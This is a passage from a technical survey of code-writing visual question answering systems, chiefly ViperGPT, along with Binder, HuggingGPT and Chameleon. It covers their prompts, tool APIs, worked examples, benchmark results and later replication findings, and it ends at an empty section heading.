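Within GQA, CodeVQA improved most, by roughly 30%, on questions about left and right or top and bottom, which makes sense because captions rarely give exact positions and `get_pos` does. CodeVQA also did better on questions that join two conditions with "and", but this advantage disappeared when a different language model, text-davinci-003, answered from the captions. So some of the code's benefit came from working around a weakness of one language model.

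CodeVQA gained more from the choice of examples than from writing code. Subramanian and colleagues wrote programs for 50 training questions per dataset, and for each new GQA question the system puts the 12 most similar training questions and their programs in the prompt. On 2,000 GQA validation questions, CodeVQA's accuracy was 55.3% with these examples and 50.7% with random ones. When the baseline also used similar examples, CodeVQA scored 3.2 points higher.

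### Binder: model calls inside a database query

Binder came out a month before VisProg and works mainly on tables. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, start from a limitation of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a table lists shirts, their sales and the countries where they were made, and someone asks for the best-selling shirt from North America. SQL can sort by sales, but the table doesn't say which countries are in North America. Binder lets Codex put a question to a language model in the middle of the query:

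```sql
SELECT shirt FROM t
WHERE f("North America?"; made_in) = 'yes'
ORDER BY sales DESC LIMIT 1
```

An extended interpreter handles the `f` call first. It sends the `made_in` column and the question to Codex and gets back a column of yes-or-no answers. A standard SQL engine then runs the rest of the query. Another version of `f` returns a single value, for questions such as which shirt is the most formal. In Binder, Codex must decide where to call `f` as it writes the query, whereas Chain of Code falls back on the model after a Python error. Among 100 wrong answers from Binder, 32 came from programs that lacked a call they needed.

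With 14 in-context examples, Binder scored 64.6% on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables. Codex scored 61.1% when it wrote plain SQL and 48.7% when it answered directly. On TabFact, where the task is to check a statement against a table, the scores were 85.1%, 80.7% and 72.6%. About 20% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions have no SQL annotation because plain SQL can't express them, and Cheng and colleagues scored these separately on the development set:

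| Method | Questions with an SQL annotation | Questions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, direct answer | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| Codex, plain SQL | 68.4% | 31.2% |
| Binder | 71.8% | 41.3% |

Binder did about as well as answering directly on the questions that SQL can't express, and slightly better than SQL on the others. Its main benefit is therefore that one system handles both kinds well. Plain SQL still answered 31.2% of the first kind correctly, partly by luck. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 of these questions that both methods had answered correctly, and found that a third of the SQL programs were right by accident, compared with 12% of Binder's.

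Binder also handles large tables well, because Codex sees only the column names and the first three rows when it writes the program. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged some tables to as many as 500 rows, Binder's accuracy fell slightly. Direct answering became much less accurate, because rows had to be cut from tables too long for Codex's input.

### HuggingGPT and Chameleon: lists of tools to run

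HuggingGPT and Chameleon, both from spring 2023, give the language model a simpler planning job. It lists the tools, and ordinary software runs them.

In *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT turns a request into a list of tasks in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Each task has four fields: its type, an ID number, the IDs of the tasks it depends on, and its inputs. Suppose a user wants a new picture of a girl reading in the same pose as a person in a photograph. Task 0 detects the pose. Task 1 depends on task 0 and generates the picture. Its inputs include a placeholder that the software replaces with task 0's output. Tasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

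The plan names only types of task. For each type, the software takes the most downloaded models from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and ChatGPT picks one from their descriptions. After the models have run, ChatGPT reads the results and writes the reply. This design makes it easy to add models, but it gives up exact calculation. If someone asks how many objects are in a picture, a detector returns boxes and ChatGPT has to count them itself.

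Shen and colleagues had people judge HuggingGPT on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 controlling the system, the judges rated 78% of the plans as reasonable, but the system fulfilled only 63% of the requests. On 46 complex requests for which experts had written the correct plans, GPT-4 got 41% of the sequential plans right and 58% of those with branching dependencies, compared with 18% and 21% for GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues didn't test HuggingGPT on benchmarks such as GQA, so its accuracy can't be compared with VisProg's.

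*Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses even simpler plans, in which the language model lists the modules to run in order but doesn't specify their inputs. For a question about which kind of persuasion an advertisement uses, the plan is to detect the text in the image, retrieve background knowledge, write a solution and extract the answer. Each module reads the question and a shared store of earlier results, adds its own output, and passes both on. Hand-written code for each module determines what it reads and changes. If a plan breaks certain rules, the system replaces it with a default one.

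Chameleon's Program Generator module has a language model write Python, which another module runs. Chameleon's overall plan can't contain loops or conditions, although this Python can. Chameleon also doesn't revise its plan based on what the modules return.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | ScienceQA (school science, some with images) | TabMWP (math problems with tables) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 83.99% | 90.81% |
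| Program of Thoughts | – | 96.93% |
| Chameleon | 86.54% | 98.78% |

Lu and colleagues report that Chameleon beat the best published few-shot result on ScienceQA by 11.37 points. That earlier result used GPT-3, and GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting gains 8.82 of those points without any tools. Chameleon's tools helped mainly on questions with images, where they raised the score from 71.5% to 77.6%. On questions without context, Chameleon did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 produced only 11 different plans for ScienceQA and 19 for TabMWP, so a few fixed sequences of tools would have covered most questions in both benchmarks.

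### What each kind of plan can express

| System | What the language model writes | What runs it | Loops | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | One module call per line | Custom interpreter | No | Only inside an `Eval` expression |
| CodeVQA | Python | Python interpreter | Yes | Yes |
| Binder | SQL or Python with language-model calls | Extended interpreter, with Codex answering the calls | In Python; SQL applies a condition to every row | Yes |
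| HuggingGPT | JSON list of tasks and dependencies | Software that runs tasks in order of dependency | No | No |
| Chameleon | Ordered list of module names | Software that runs modules in that order | Only in the Python that one module writes | Only in the Python that one module writes |

To answer "Is every skier wearing a helmet?", a Python program can find the skiers, loop over them and stop at the first one without a helmet. A VisProg program can find all the skiers with `Loc`, but it needs a separate line to ask about each one. GPT-3 writes the program without seeing the picture, so it can't match the number of lines to the number of skiers. The program could instead pass the whole question to `Vqa`, but then it would add nothing. HuggingGPT has the same problem because it fixes the number of tasks in its plan before running any of the expert models.

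Surís and colleagues chose unrestricted Python for ViperGPT partly for this reason. They also point out that Codex was trained on large amounts of Python from the internet, whereas the examples in the prompt are GPT-3's only source for VisProg's language. Lu and colleagues prefer lists, which they argue are less prone to errors and easier for people with little programming experience to read and debug.

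Some evidence supports their first claim. *m&m's* (2024), by Ma, Huang and colleagues, including Gupta, had ten language models plan 882 tasks with 33 tools, once in JSON and once in Python. Nearly all the models chose the right tools about equally often in both formats, but the Python plans more often failed to run. A common mistake was extracting a tool's output incorrectly before passing it on. The gap between formats was smaller for models trained specifically on code.

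Ma and colleagues used only tasks that a fixed sequence of one to three tools can solve, so the models never needed loops or conditions, which are Python's main advantage. They also counted a plan as successful if it ran without an error, even if it was the wrong plan. The result supports JSON for short, fixed sequences, at least with models from 2024 and earlier, but doesn't show which format is better for a question like the one about the helmets.

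In the same experiment, every model chose tools more accurately when it wrote the whole plan at once than when it wrote one step at a time. This is likely because models working step by step often ended the task after a message that a step had succeeded, even though part of the request was unfinished.

All of these early systems used tools that people had chosen in advance. *VisualCoding* (2026) describes later systems that build new tools while answering a question, or turn programs that worked into tools for future programs. In the paper's own method, a model writes one program for a family of tasks, revises it using labeled examples, and then reuses it unchanged.

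## How ViperGPT turns a question into an answer

Surís and colleagues released ViperGPT in March 2023. It uses Codex to write a complete Python function for each question. The prompt consists of an API specification followed by the question. Codex continues it with a function called `execute_command`, which ordinary software compiles and runs on the image or video. The function returns the answer, which can be text or a piece of the image.

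### What Codex reads

The specification is itself Python text. It defines a class for images, a class for videos and a few separate functions. (A class is a type of object together with the functions, called methods, that work on it.) Each method has a signature, which gives its name and the types of its inputs and output, and a docstring, which explains its purpose in English. Many docstrings also contain in-context examples. In condensed form, the entry for `find` looks like this:

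```python
def find(self, object_name: str) -> List[ImagePatch]:
    """Returns one patch for each matching object,
    or an empty list if there are none.

    Example: return the children
        photo = ImagePatch(image)
        return photo.find("child")
    """
```

The signature shows that the output is a list, so a program can count its items, loop over them or take the first one. According to the docstring, the list may be empty, so the program should check for that.

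The prompt omits the code that runs the object detector, for the reasons of space and interchangeability that Surís and colleagues give. Codex would have little use for that code, since writing a call to a detector doesn't require knowing how the detector works. Some methods do have a body of one or two lines in the prompt. For example, `exists` checks whether the list from `find` contains anything, and `verify_property` only passes the picture and the words to another function, whose code the prompt leaves out.

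The prompt is only text for Codex to continue, so the examples in it never have to run, and at least one of them wouldn't. The docstring of `overlaps_with` includes a program for "black cup on top of the table" that lacks a colon Python requires. The program also never calls `overlaps_with`, the method it is meant to illustrate.

### Image patches and the models behind them

An `ImagePatch` is a rectangular piece of an image that stores the positions of its borders and center. A larger `horizontal_center` means further right, and a larger `vertical_center` means higher up. A program usually starts by turning the whole image into an `ImagePatch`. Since `find` returns more patches, the program can call the same methods on them, for instance to find a dog and then look for a collar within the dog's patch.

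| Function | What it returns | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | A patch for each object that matches a phrase | GLIP, an object detector |
| `exists` | Whether there is such an object | GLIP |
| `verify_property` | Whether an object has a property, such as being wooden | X-VLM, a model that scores how well words match a picture |
| `best_text_match` | The phrase in a list that best matches a patch | X-VLM |
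| `best_image_match` | The patch in a list that best matches a phrase | X-VLM |
| `compute_depth` | The median depth of a patch, smaller for nearer objects | MiDaS, a depth-estimation model |
| `simple_query` | A short answer to a question about a patch | BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures |
| `crop`, `overlaps_with`, `distance` | A smaller patch, whether two boxes overlap, and the gap between two patches | Ordinary Python |
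| `llm_query` | An answer to a question in text | GPT-3 |
| `select_answer` | The option that best fits a description | GPT-3 |

GLIP accepts short noun phrases such as "golden retriever", so Codex isn't limited to a fixed list of categories. Surís and colleagues chose X-VLM over the better-known CLIP because it is better at detecting attributes. According to its docstring, `verify_property` assumes that the object is present. If `find` mistakes a table for a bookcase and the program then checks whether the bookcase is wooden, X-VLM still returns true or false. `distance` measures pixels in the flat image, so two people can be measured as close together even if one stands far behind the other.

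BLIP-2 is an end-to-end model that could answer the original question by itself, but Surís and colleagues argue that such models work best on small, simple steps. They compare the expert models to people's fast pattern recognition, and the program to slow, analytic thought.

In one of the paper's GQA examples, the question is whether there are water bottles to the right of the wooden bookcase. The program calls `find` for bookcases, and X-VLM confirms that the first one is made of wood. It then calls `find` for water bottles and compares horizontal positions. The first bottle's center is at 608.5 and the bookcase's is at 239.0, so the program returns "yes". If no bottle had been to the right of this bookcase, the program would have returned "no" without checking for other wooden bookcases. That is a fair reading of "the bookcase", but Codex wrote the program without information about how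 many bookcases the photograph contained.

### Running the program

Codex outputs the function as text. ViperGPT compiles it and runs it in the standard Python interpreter, so the program can also use standard libraries such as `math` and `datetime`.

The expert models are large, so the released code loads each one once, in its own process. Many programs can run at the same time and send requests to these processes. If several programs call BLIP-2 at about the same time, its process handles their requests as a batch and returns each program's result separately.

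Running code that nobody has read is risky. In the notes to their software, Surís and colleagues warn that they have no direct control over what Codex writes, and recommend running the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. The setting that runs programs automatically on whole datasets is off by default. They consider malicious code unlikely because the prompt offers no functions for handling files. But Python has built-in functions for this, and the specification doesn't prevent a program from using them.

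According to the same notes, OpenAI would withdraw access to Codex on March 23, about a week after the paper appeared. Surís and colleagues added GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as replacements but had not tested them extensively. They expected different behavior because these are chat models, trained to reply to messages, while Codex continued the text it was given.

### Eight muffins and two children

The best-known ViperGPT example is a photograph of two children and eight muffins, with the question of how many muffins each kid can have for it to be fair. With shorter variable names, Codex's program is:

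```python
def execute_command(image):
    photo = ImagePatch(image)
    muffins = photo.find("muffin")
    kids = photo.find("kid")
    return str(len(muffins) // len(kids))
```

GLIP finds eight muffins and two children, Python computes `8 // 2`, and the program returns "4". Codex, rather than an expert model, translated "fair" into an equal split and wrote that as division. It used `//`, which drops any remainder, so the answer is always a whole number of muffins.

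The same code gives other results if GLIP makes a mistake:

| What GLIP finds | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 muffins, 2 children | 8 // 2 | "4" |
| One muffin missed | 7 // 2 | "3" |
| One muffin found twice | 9 // 2 | "4" |
| One child missed | 8 // 1 | "8" |
| No muffins | 0 // 2 | "0" |
| No children | 8 // 0 | Python stops with a `ZeroDivisionError` |

Python divides correctly in every row where it produces a number. The same two counts always give the same answer, and dividing 800 muffins among 20 children is no harder than dividing eight between two. Surís and colleagues doubt that an end-to-end model would cope equally well with changing numbers. But the answer can still be wrong if the counts are wrong. If GLIP misses one muffin, the program returns "3" just as it returned "4", and the patches from `find` carry no confidence score to warn of the error. If GLIP finds one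 muffin twice, the count is wrong but the answer is still right, because `//` drops the remainder.

Only the last error is obvious, because the program stops without an answer. Codex may have guarded against it, but Surís and colleagues removed comments and error handling from the programs they printed, so the published version doesn't show whether the original checked for an empty list. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) ran ViperGPT on five sets of questions about images. Division by zero caused about 0% of the crashes on each set, probably because such questions seldom call for division.

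The other errors take some inspection to find. For example, printing the two lists behind the answer "3" would show that the detector missed a muffin.

### Questions that need outside knowledge

For some questions, the picture supplies only part of the answer. One example from OK-VQA shows a toy bear and asks what the real live version of this toy does in the winter. BLIP-2 on its own answered "ski". Surís and colleagues suggest that it picked a common winter activity. ViperGPT's program splits the question in two, roughly like this:

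```python
toy = photo.simple_query("What is this toy?")
return llm_query(f"What does a real {toy} do in the winter?")
```

BLIP-2 returns "bear", Python inserts the word into the second question, and GPT-3 answers "hibernate". GPT-3 receives only text, so the program must put all necessary information about the picture into the question, and the docstring of `llm_query` forbids mentioning "the image" or "the photo" there. If BLIP-2 had answered "teddy", GPT-3 would have had to infer that this meant a bear.

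Another program combines this method with a loop. The user requests a drink with zero alcohol from a photograph of several bottles. The program finds the drinks, uses BLIP-2 to name each one, and queries GPT-3 on whether it contains alcohol. GPT-3 returns "yes" for gin, Tullamore Dew (a whiskey) and Bacardi, and "no" for Dr Pepper, so the program returns the image patch that shows the Dr Pepper. The code tests whether GPT-3's reply is exactly "no", so a correct reply in a full sentence would fail. If that happened with every soft drink, the program would return nothing.

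### Questions about videos

A `VideoSegment` stores a video and the start and end times of the part being considered. Its `trim` method returns a shorter segment, and `frame_iterator` returns each frame in turn as an `ImagePatch`. ViperGPT has no model that processes motion, so a program that answers a question about a video has to choose still frames and use the image tools on them.

For example, one NExT-QA question asks what a boy did after he dropped the sparkles on the floor. The program's search for the right moment looks approximately like this:

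```python
for i, picture in enumerate(video.frame_iterator()):
    has_both = picture.exists("boy") and picture.exists("sparkles")
    if has_both and picture.simple_query("Is he dropping them?") == "yes":
        break
```

If `has_both` is false, Python skips the rest of the condition, so BLIP-2 runs only on frames in which GLIP has found both a boy and sparkles. The search ended at frame 25, and the program moved on to frame 26 because the question contains the word "after". If no frame had passed the test, the program would have used the middle of the video.

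BLIP-2 described the boy in frame 26 as "a child running with fire in his hands". The program passed this description to `select_answer`, along with the question and the five possible answers, and GPT-3 chose "pick it up", which was right. The description doesn't mention picking anything up, so GPT-3 must have relied partly on which option seemed plausible. The evidence was stronger for a question about how a black dog positions himself at the end of a video. The program took the last frame, BLIP-2 described a black dog sitting in the grass, and GPT-3 chose "sit on the ground".

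Surís and colleagues describe these programs as showing emergent causal and temporal reasoning. The temporal reasoning is visible in the code, which turns "after" into the next frame and "at the end" into the last one. Causal questions seem to depend more on GPT-3. The prompt's example of a "why" question is why a man in a red hat puts his arm down. The program for it uses BLIP-2 to describe the last frame and what the man is doing there, then calls `select_answer` to choose a reason.

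Going through a video frame by frame means the system never has to fit the whole video into a graphics card's memory at once, but it also makes small mistakes easy. Another published program finds the frame in which a woman hugs a girl, then goes back one frame to find the two kids who were furthest from the woman just before the hug. If the hug were already under way in frame 0, going back one would give frame −1, which in ViperGPT's examples means the last frame of the video.

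### One comment, two programs

Codex writes the program without seeing the image, but a user can make up for some of this by adding facts to the question. Surís and colleagues asked ViperGPT to return the car in the correct lane of a road, which depends on the country. Above the question they put a comment that the picture had been taken in the US, and in a second run they changed this to the UK. Codex wrote the same loop both times except for one symbol:

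| Country in the comment | Test for each car |
|---|---|
| US | `car.horizontal_center > image.horizontal_center` |
| UK | `car.horizontal_center < image.horizontal_center` |

One program returned a car and the other returned `None`, Python's value for "nothing", on the same photograph. The specification contains nothing about driving, so Codex evidently used traffic rules it had learned in training.

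Both programs assume that the camera is in the middle of the road and that the cars are driving away from it. An oncoming car in the US that correctly keeps to its right appears on the left of such a picture, so the US program would reject it. The comment supplied the country, but the programs also needed the direction of each car, which neither checks.

### A different prompt for each benchmark

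For each benchmark, Surís and colleagues used a specification shorter than the full one. They selected some of the tools and wrote examples in the style of the benchmark's questions.

| Benchmark | Tools in the specification | What the programs return |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ | `find`, `exists`, `verify_property`, `best_image_match`, `compute_depth`, `crop`, `overlaps_with`, `distance` | A patch |
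| GQA | The same, plus `simple_query`, `best_text_match` and a function that turns true or false into "yes" or "no" | A short answer |
| OK-VQA | `simple_query`, `llm_query` | A short answer |
| NExT-QA | `find`, `exists`, `simple_query`, `best_text_match`, `best_image_match` and the video class with `select_answer` | One of five options |

These selections suit the tasks. RefCOCO answers are boxes, so a tool that answers in words would mostly be a distraction. The RefCOCO examples show how to turn a phrase such as "chair at the front" into code that finds the chairs, sorts them by depth and returns the nearest. The OK-VQA programs can't detect, crop or count anything and can only put questions to BLIP-2 and GPT-3. That is enough for the question about the toy bear but would not be for the one about the muffins.

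The selections also meant that a person had made part of the plan before Codex saw the question. With the OK-VQA prompt, for instance, Codex didn't have to decide whether a question called for outside knowledge or for measuring positions. Khandelwal and colleagues found that without this help, when every benchmark got the full set of image tools, ViperGPT's average lead over BLIP-2 disappeared. They couldn't repeat the original tests exactly, because only the full specification was public and not the prompts for each task.

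The questions about the muffins, the drinks and the hug come from a separate set of demonstrations. For these, Surís and colleagues combined examples from the benchmark prompts and wrote no new ones. The demonstrations are therefore better evidence than the benchmarks that Codex can combine the tools in ways the prompt doesn't show. But the researchers picked these few questions to illustrate the system, so they don't show how often it succeeds.

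Surís and colleagues also state that ViperGPT can work without in-context examples, unlike CodeVQA. All the benchmark prompts they describe contain some.

### Passing the whole question to BLIP-2

Several examples in the prompts show Codex how to fall back on BLIP-2 when a step fails. In one GQA example, the question is whether there is a backpack to the right of the man. The program first looks for a man. If GLIP doesn't find one, the program passes the entire question to `simple_query` and returns BLIP-2's answer. If GLIP finds a man but no backpack, the program returns "no", because the question presupposes a man but not a backpack. BLIP-2 may therefore still answer correctly when GLIP misses the man, but if GLIP misses a backpack to his right, the program wrongly returns "no".

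For other questions, the prompt recommends skipping the detector. The docstring of `simple_query` includes the example "What is in front of the horse?", with a comment that the program should "ask directly" because the question contains a relation. The comment also lists the relations "around", "next to", "on", "near", "on top of" and "behind". Box coordinates are probably a poor guide to such relations, since a cup on a table and a cup behind the table can have nearly the same box.

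However, the GQA specification gives inconsistent advice. It contains this comment, but its example of the black cup on top of the table compares the heights of the two boxes. Codex can follow either. *CobraVPS* (2025) describes a later system that picks a code template for each type of question. It gives an example where ViperGPT's program tested whether the boxes around a wire and a fence overlapped, although the question was about something else. The later system passed the question directly to `simple_query`.

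The OK-VQA example uses both routes. For the question of who is famous for allegedly doing this in a lightning storm, the program uses BLIP-2 to identify the action and GPT-3 to name a person known for it. It also uses BLIP-2 to answer the original question directly. The function `process_guesses`, which the published specification doesn't document, takes both guesses and returns the final answer.

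Khandelwal and colleagues report that ViperGPT also tends to default to BLIP-2 on difficult questions. Their example, from a set of school science questions called ScienceQA, is whether a baby's hand opens a cabinet door by pushing or pulling. The answer depends on how the fingers curl over the edge of the door, and it is hard to write a program that checks for this without seeing the picture. When a program consists of a single `simple_query` call with the original question, ViperGPT returns BLIP-2's answer.

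### Seven claimed advantages

Surís and colleagues list seven advantages of their approach:

| Claim | Their reason |
|---|---|
| Interpretable | Every step is a line of code, and its result is open to inspection |
| Logical | Python's own operators do the logic and arithmetic |
| Flexible | Adding a tool only requires adding its specification |
| Compositional | The program breaks a task into smaller steps |
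| Adaptable | When an expert model improves, so does the whole system |
| Training-free | A new task requires no retraining |
| General | One system handles all the tasks |

The claim about logic holds up best, within the limits that the muffin example shows, and it also covers negation. On their project page, Surís and colleagues describe negation in ViperGPT as "programmatic, not neural". To find an animal that isn't eating, a program checks each animal for the property "eating" and reverses the result with Python's `not`, so the vision model doesn't have to process the word "not".

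ViperGPT is "training-free" and "general" in that its models stay the same across tasks, but someone had to adapt the prompts to each benchmark. Its flexibility has a similar limit, because a specification is enough to make a new tool available, but Codex may need examples before it uses the tool in the right places, as the comment about the horse suggests.

Surís and colleagues overstate ViperGPT's adaptability when they write that better modules "will result in a direct improvement". That is plausible if the module was causing the errors. A better detector would fix the missed muffin, but not a program that treats an oncoming car as being in the wrong lane. In later tests of VisProg, which has a similar design, a newer detector and question-answering model left the GQA score practically unchanged.

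To support the claim of interpretability, Surís and colleagues tested how much the programs depend on each tool. They disabled one tool at a time by making it return an uninformative default value. For example, `find` could always return the whole picture. They chose this method because nobody had labeled the correct intermediate results, and because programs that use a tool may answer questions of different difficulty from programs that don't. They then reran the same programs and measured how far the average IoU on RefCOCO fell among those that used the tool. Python operations such as sorting and comparing turned out to be about as important as the vision models. This experiment would be hard to run on an end-to-end model, which has no separate part for sorting. It measures how much the answers depend on a tool but doesn't measure how often the tool is right.

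### In what sense the program explains the answer

Surís and colleagues say that because the final result comes directly from the intermediate values, those values give a "fully faithful interpretation" of how the system reached its answer. This is true of the program itself. It got the answer "4" by dividing the length of one list by the length of another, and anyone could work out what it would have returned for different lengths. We can't be as sure of an explanation that a model writes after answering, because the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

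In earlier work on neural module networks, Subramanian and colleagues used a stricter definition. They counted a module as faithful only if its outputs were correct, meaning similar to what a person would expect. Under this definition, a `find` that misses a muffin is unfaithful in that instance, even though the program runs exactly as written. The "faithfulness by construction" that Surís and colleagues claim therefore holds only in the weaker sense that the intermediate values determine the answer.

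Each expert model is also as opaque as any other neural network. The list from `find` shows that GLIP missed a muffin but not why. When BLIP-2 outputs "red" for a flower's color, the program records the word but not whether the answer was based on the petals in the image or on the most common color for such flowers. The choice of program is opaque in the same way, since the code shows that Codex treated "fair" as an equal split but not why.

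A program therefore explains more when it divides the question into smaller steps. The muffin program leaves only two detections unexplained. A program that passes the whole question to BLIP-2 is just as faithful but explains nothing, because one network produces the entire answer.

Systems that let a model look at the picture while it uses tools can lack even the weaker kind of faithfulness. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined two such systems, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which can crop the picture for a closer look before they answer. They tested both on questions about small objects in large photographs and had GPT-4o judge whether at least one crop contained the object in question. GPT-4o judged that this was so for only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. In one of their examples, the model crops the wrong region, describes it inaccurately and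 still answers correctly.

Hou and colleagues suspect that the models often guess from cues such as the wording of the answer options. The models also have the full photograph, so they may sometimes have seen the object there without needing the crop. In either case, the crops don't reliably show how the models reached their answers. When a ViperGPT program crops a region and passes only that region to BLIP-2, the answer has to come from the crop and the question. If the region is wrong, BLIP-2 can still guess correctly, but the record shows which region it received.

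## ViperGPT's scores and what repeat tests found

In 2023, Surís and colleagues reported that ViperGPT beat every zero-shot system they compared it with. Later researchers reproduced only part of that lead. Much of it seems to have depended on the hand-written prompts. On the video benchmark, a language model did about as well as ViperGPT without seeing the videos. In later tests, the advantage was clearest in counting.

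### The scores from 2023

In this table, the supervised systems had trained on examples from the benchmark, and the other systems had not.

| Benchmark | ViperGPT | Its own expert model alone | Best other zero-shot system | Best supervised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 72.0% | 55.0% (GLIP) | 58.6% (ReCLIP) | 94.0% (OFA) |
| RefCOCO+ | 67.0% | 52.2% (GLIP) | 60.5% (ReCLIP) | 91.7% (OFA) |
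| GQA | 48.1% | 44.7% (BLIP-2) | 44.7% (BLIP-2) | 72.1% (CRF) |
| OK-VQA | 51.9% | 45.9% (BLIP-2) | 50.6% (Flamingo) | 58.8% (PromptCap) |
| NExT-QA, all questions | 60.0% | – | – | 63.1% (HiTeA) |
| NExT-QA, hard temporal questions | 49.8% | – | – | 48.6% (HiTeA) |
| NExT-QA, hard causal questions | 56.4% | – | – | 47.8% (HiTeA) |

Comparing ViperGPT with its own expert models is most informative, because it shows how much the programs added. The largest gain was on RefCOCO, where ViperGPT scored 17 points higher than GLIP. GLIP works best with short noun phrases, whereas a program can, for example, find all the chairs and then pick the nearest. The gain was still 14.8 points on RefCOCO+, which bans location words, so comparing positions can't fully explain the improvement. X-VLM, which picks the patch that best fits a description, probably helped too.

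On OK-VQA, ViperGPT scored six points higher than BLIP-2, the best earlier system that used only public resources, and 1.3 points higher than Flamingo, which DeepMind had not released. Surís and colleagues emphasize the lead over BLIP-2. Unlike BLIP-2 alone, ViperGPT could get facts from GPT-3.

The ViperGPT paper does not compare ViperGPT with any other zero-shot system on NExT-QA. It calls ViperGPT's result "on par" with the best supervised model, although ViperGPT scored 3.1 points lower on the full set. ViperGPT did beat that model on the hard questions, with a lead of 8.6 points on the causal ones.

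### Switching off one tool at a time

Surís and colleagues also disabled one tool at a time to see how far the RefCOCO score of the same programs fell.

For example, the program for "chair at the front" finds the chairs, sorts them by depth and returns the first. If a test makes `find` always return the whole photograph, the program returns the whole photograph too, and for a chair whose box covers 15% of it, the IoU is 0.15. If the test makes `compute_depth` give every chair the same depth, sorting leaves the list unchanged, and the program returns whichever chair GLIP listed first. With two chairs, that may still be the right one. Disabling the sorting step has the same effect, which helps explain why Python operations mattered about as much as the vision models.

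A small drop in the score when a tool is disabled suggests that the tool contributes little. Surís and colleagues hope that such tests can also show which models to improve, but a large drop doesn't mean that a tool needs improving, since disabling a perfect detector would also cause a large drop.

### One prompt for every benchmark

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much of ViperGPT's lead depended on a separate prompt for each benchmark. They gave it a single general prompt with all the image tools, kept the original Codex model and expert models, and ran BLIP-2 alone for comparison.

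| Lead over BLIP-2, in points | Original prompts | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | +6.2 | +2.1 |
| OK-VQA | +11.1 | −3.6 |
| Average | +8.7 | −0.8 |

The average covers only these two benchmarks because no others have both sets of scores. The +8.7 also exceeds the lead that Surís and colleagues reported, because Khandelwal and colleagues measured BLIP-2 scores 3 to 5 points below those its developers had found. They ran BLIP-2 with ViperGPT's settings, which include lower numerical precision. ViperGPT's original lead over the developers' scores averaged 4.7 points.

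Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the lost advantage had come from choosing tools for each task. But the general prompt also lacked the examples written for each benchmark. The original prompts for each task were unavailable, so the experiment can't show whether the tools or the examples mattered more.

They then removed tools from the prompt. Codex wrote new programs and could use other tools, whereas in the test by Surís and colleagues the programs stayed the same when a tool stopped working. The table covers two further benchmarks. VQAv2 has fairly simple questions about photographs, and A-OKVQA is a successor to OK-VQA that also calls for common sense.

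| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, multiple choice | ScienceQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8% | 51.1% | 59.5% | 63.5% | 26.2% | 37.0% |
| ViperGPT, general prompt | 63.9% | 52.6% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 52.9% | 36.0% |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0% | 46.9% | 49.6% | 44.9% | 43.1% | 33.2% |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 53.8% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 47.7% |
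| Step-by-step questions | 57.8% | 47.7% | 45.1% | 55.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% |

Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept an average of 84% of its score on the four benchmarks with free-form answers. This is surprising because none of the remaining tools can generate a description of a picture. X-VLM, for example, can only select from phrases that the program supplies.

With BLIP-2 as its only tool, ViperGPT kept 95% of its score on free-answer questions and did better than the full system on multiple-choice questions. Khandelwal and colleagues take this as a sign that BLIP-2 accounts for most of ViperGPT's performance. They also note that many of the programs ViperGPT wrote in this setup passed the question to BLIP-2 in one step.

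ViperGPT's only large lead over BLIP-2 is on multiple-choice A-OKVQA, and that lead may have little to do with vision. BLIP-2 answered 63.5% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly in its own words but only 26.2% when it had to pick an option. Khandelwal and colleagues counted as BLIP-2's choice the option to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. For ViperGPT, they listed the options in the prompt and had GPT-3 match the program's answer to the closest one. BLIP-2 might have done much better with the same matching step.

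### How the scoring rule changes the result

The free-answer scores in that table come from a language model that graded the answers. The usual rule for OK-VQA and A-OKVQA compares an answer with those of ten people and gives full credit if at least three of them wrote the same answer as the system. An answer of "riding a horse" gets no credit if they wrote "horseback riding". Khandelwal and colleagues instead showed GPT-3 the question, the accepted answers and the system's answer, and had it decide whether the system's answer was correct.

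| System | OK-VQA, matching | OK-VQA, judge | A-OKVQA, matching | A-OKVQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 40.8% | 59.5% | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| ViperGPT, general prompt | 37.2% | 57.1% | 39.5% | 61.7% |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 7.7% | 49.6% | 4.9% | 44.9% |

Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT scores only 7.7% on OK-VQA by matching, but 50% according to the judge. Its answers probably come mostly from GPT-3, which tends to write longer phrases than the one or two words that people gave. The finding that ViperGPT keeps 84% of its score without BLIP-2 therefore depends on using the judge. By matching, its average over the four benchmarks falls by about half, from 45.7% to 22.4%.

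The scoring rule can also change which system scores higher. On A-OKVQA, ViperGPT with the general prompt leads BLIP-2 by 7.7 points under matching but trails by 1.8 according to the judge. The order also reverses on VQAv2, where the differences are about one point.

Khandelwal and colleagues checked the judge on samples of 50 questions from three benchmarks. When the judge and the matching rule gave different results, the judge was right 93% of the time. This is good evidence that matching is too strict, but the check didn't include OK-VQA or the version without BLIP-2, where the two rules differ most. The judge was also the same GPT-3 model that ViperGPT uses for `llm_query`, so it may have been more likely to accept its own wrong answers.

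### Programs or step-by-step questions

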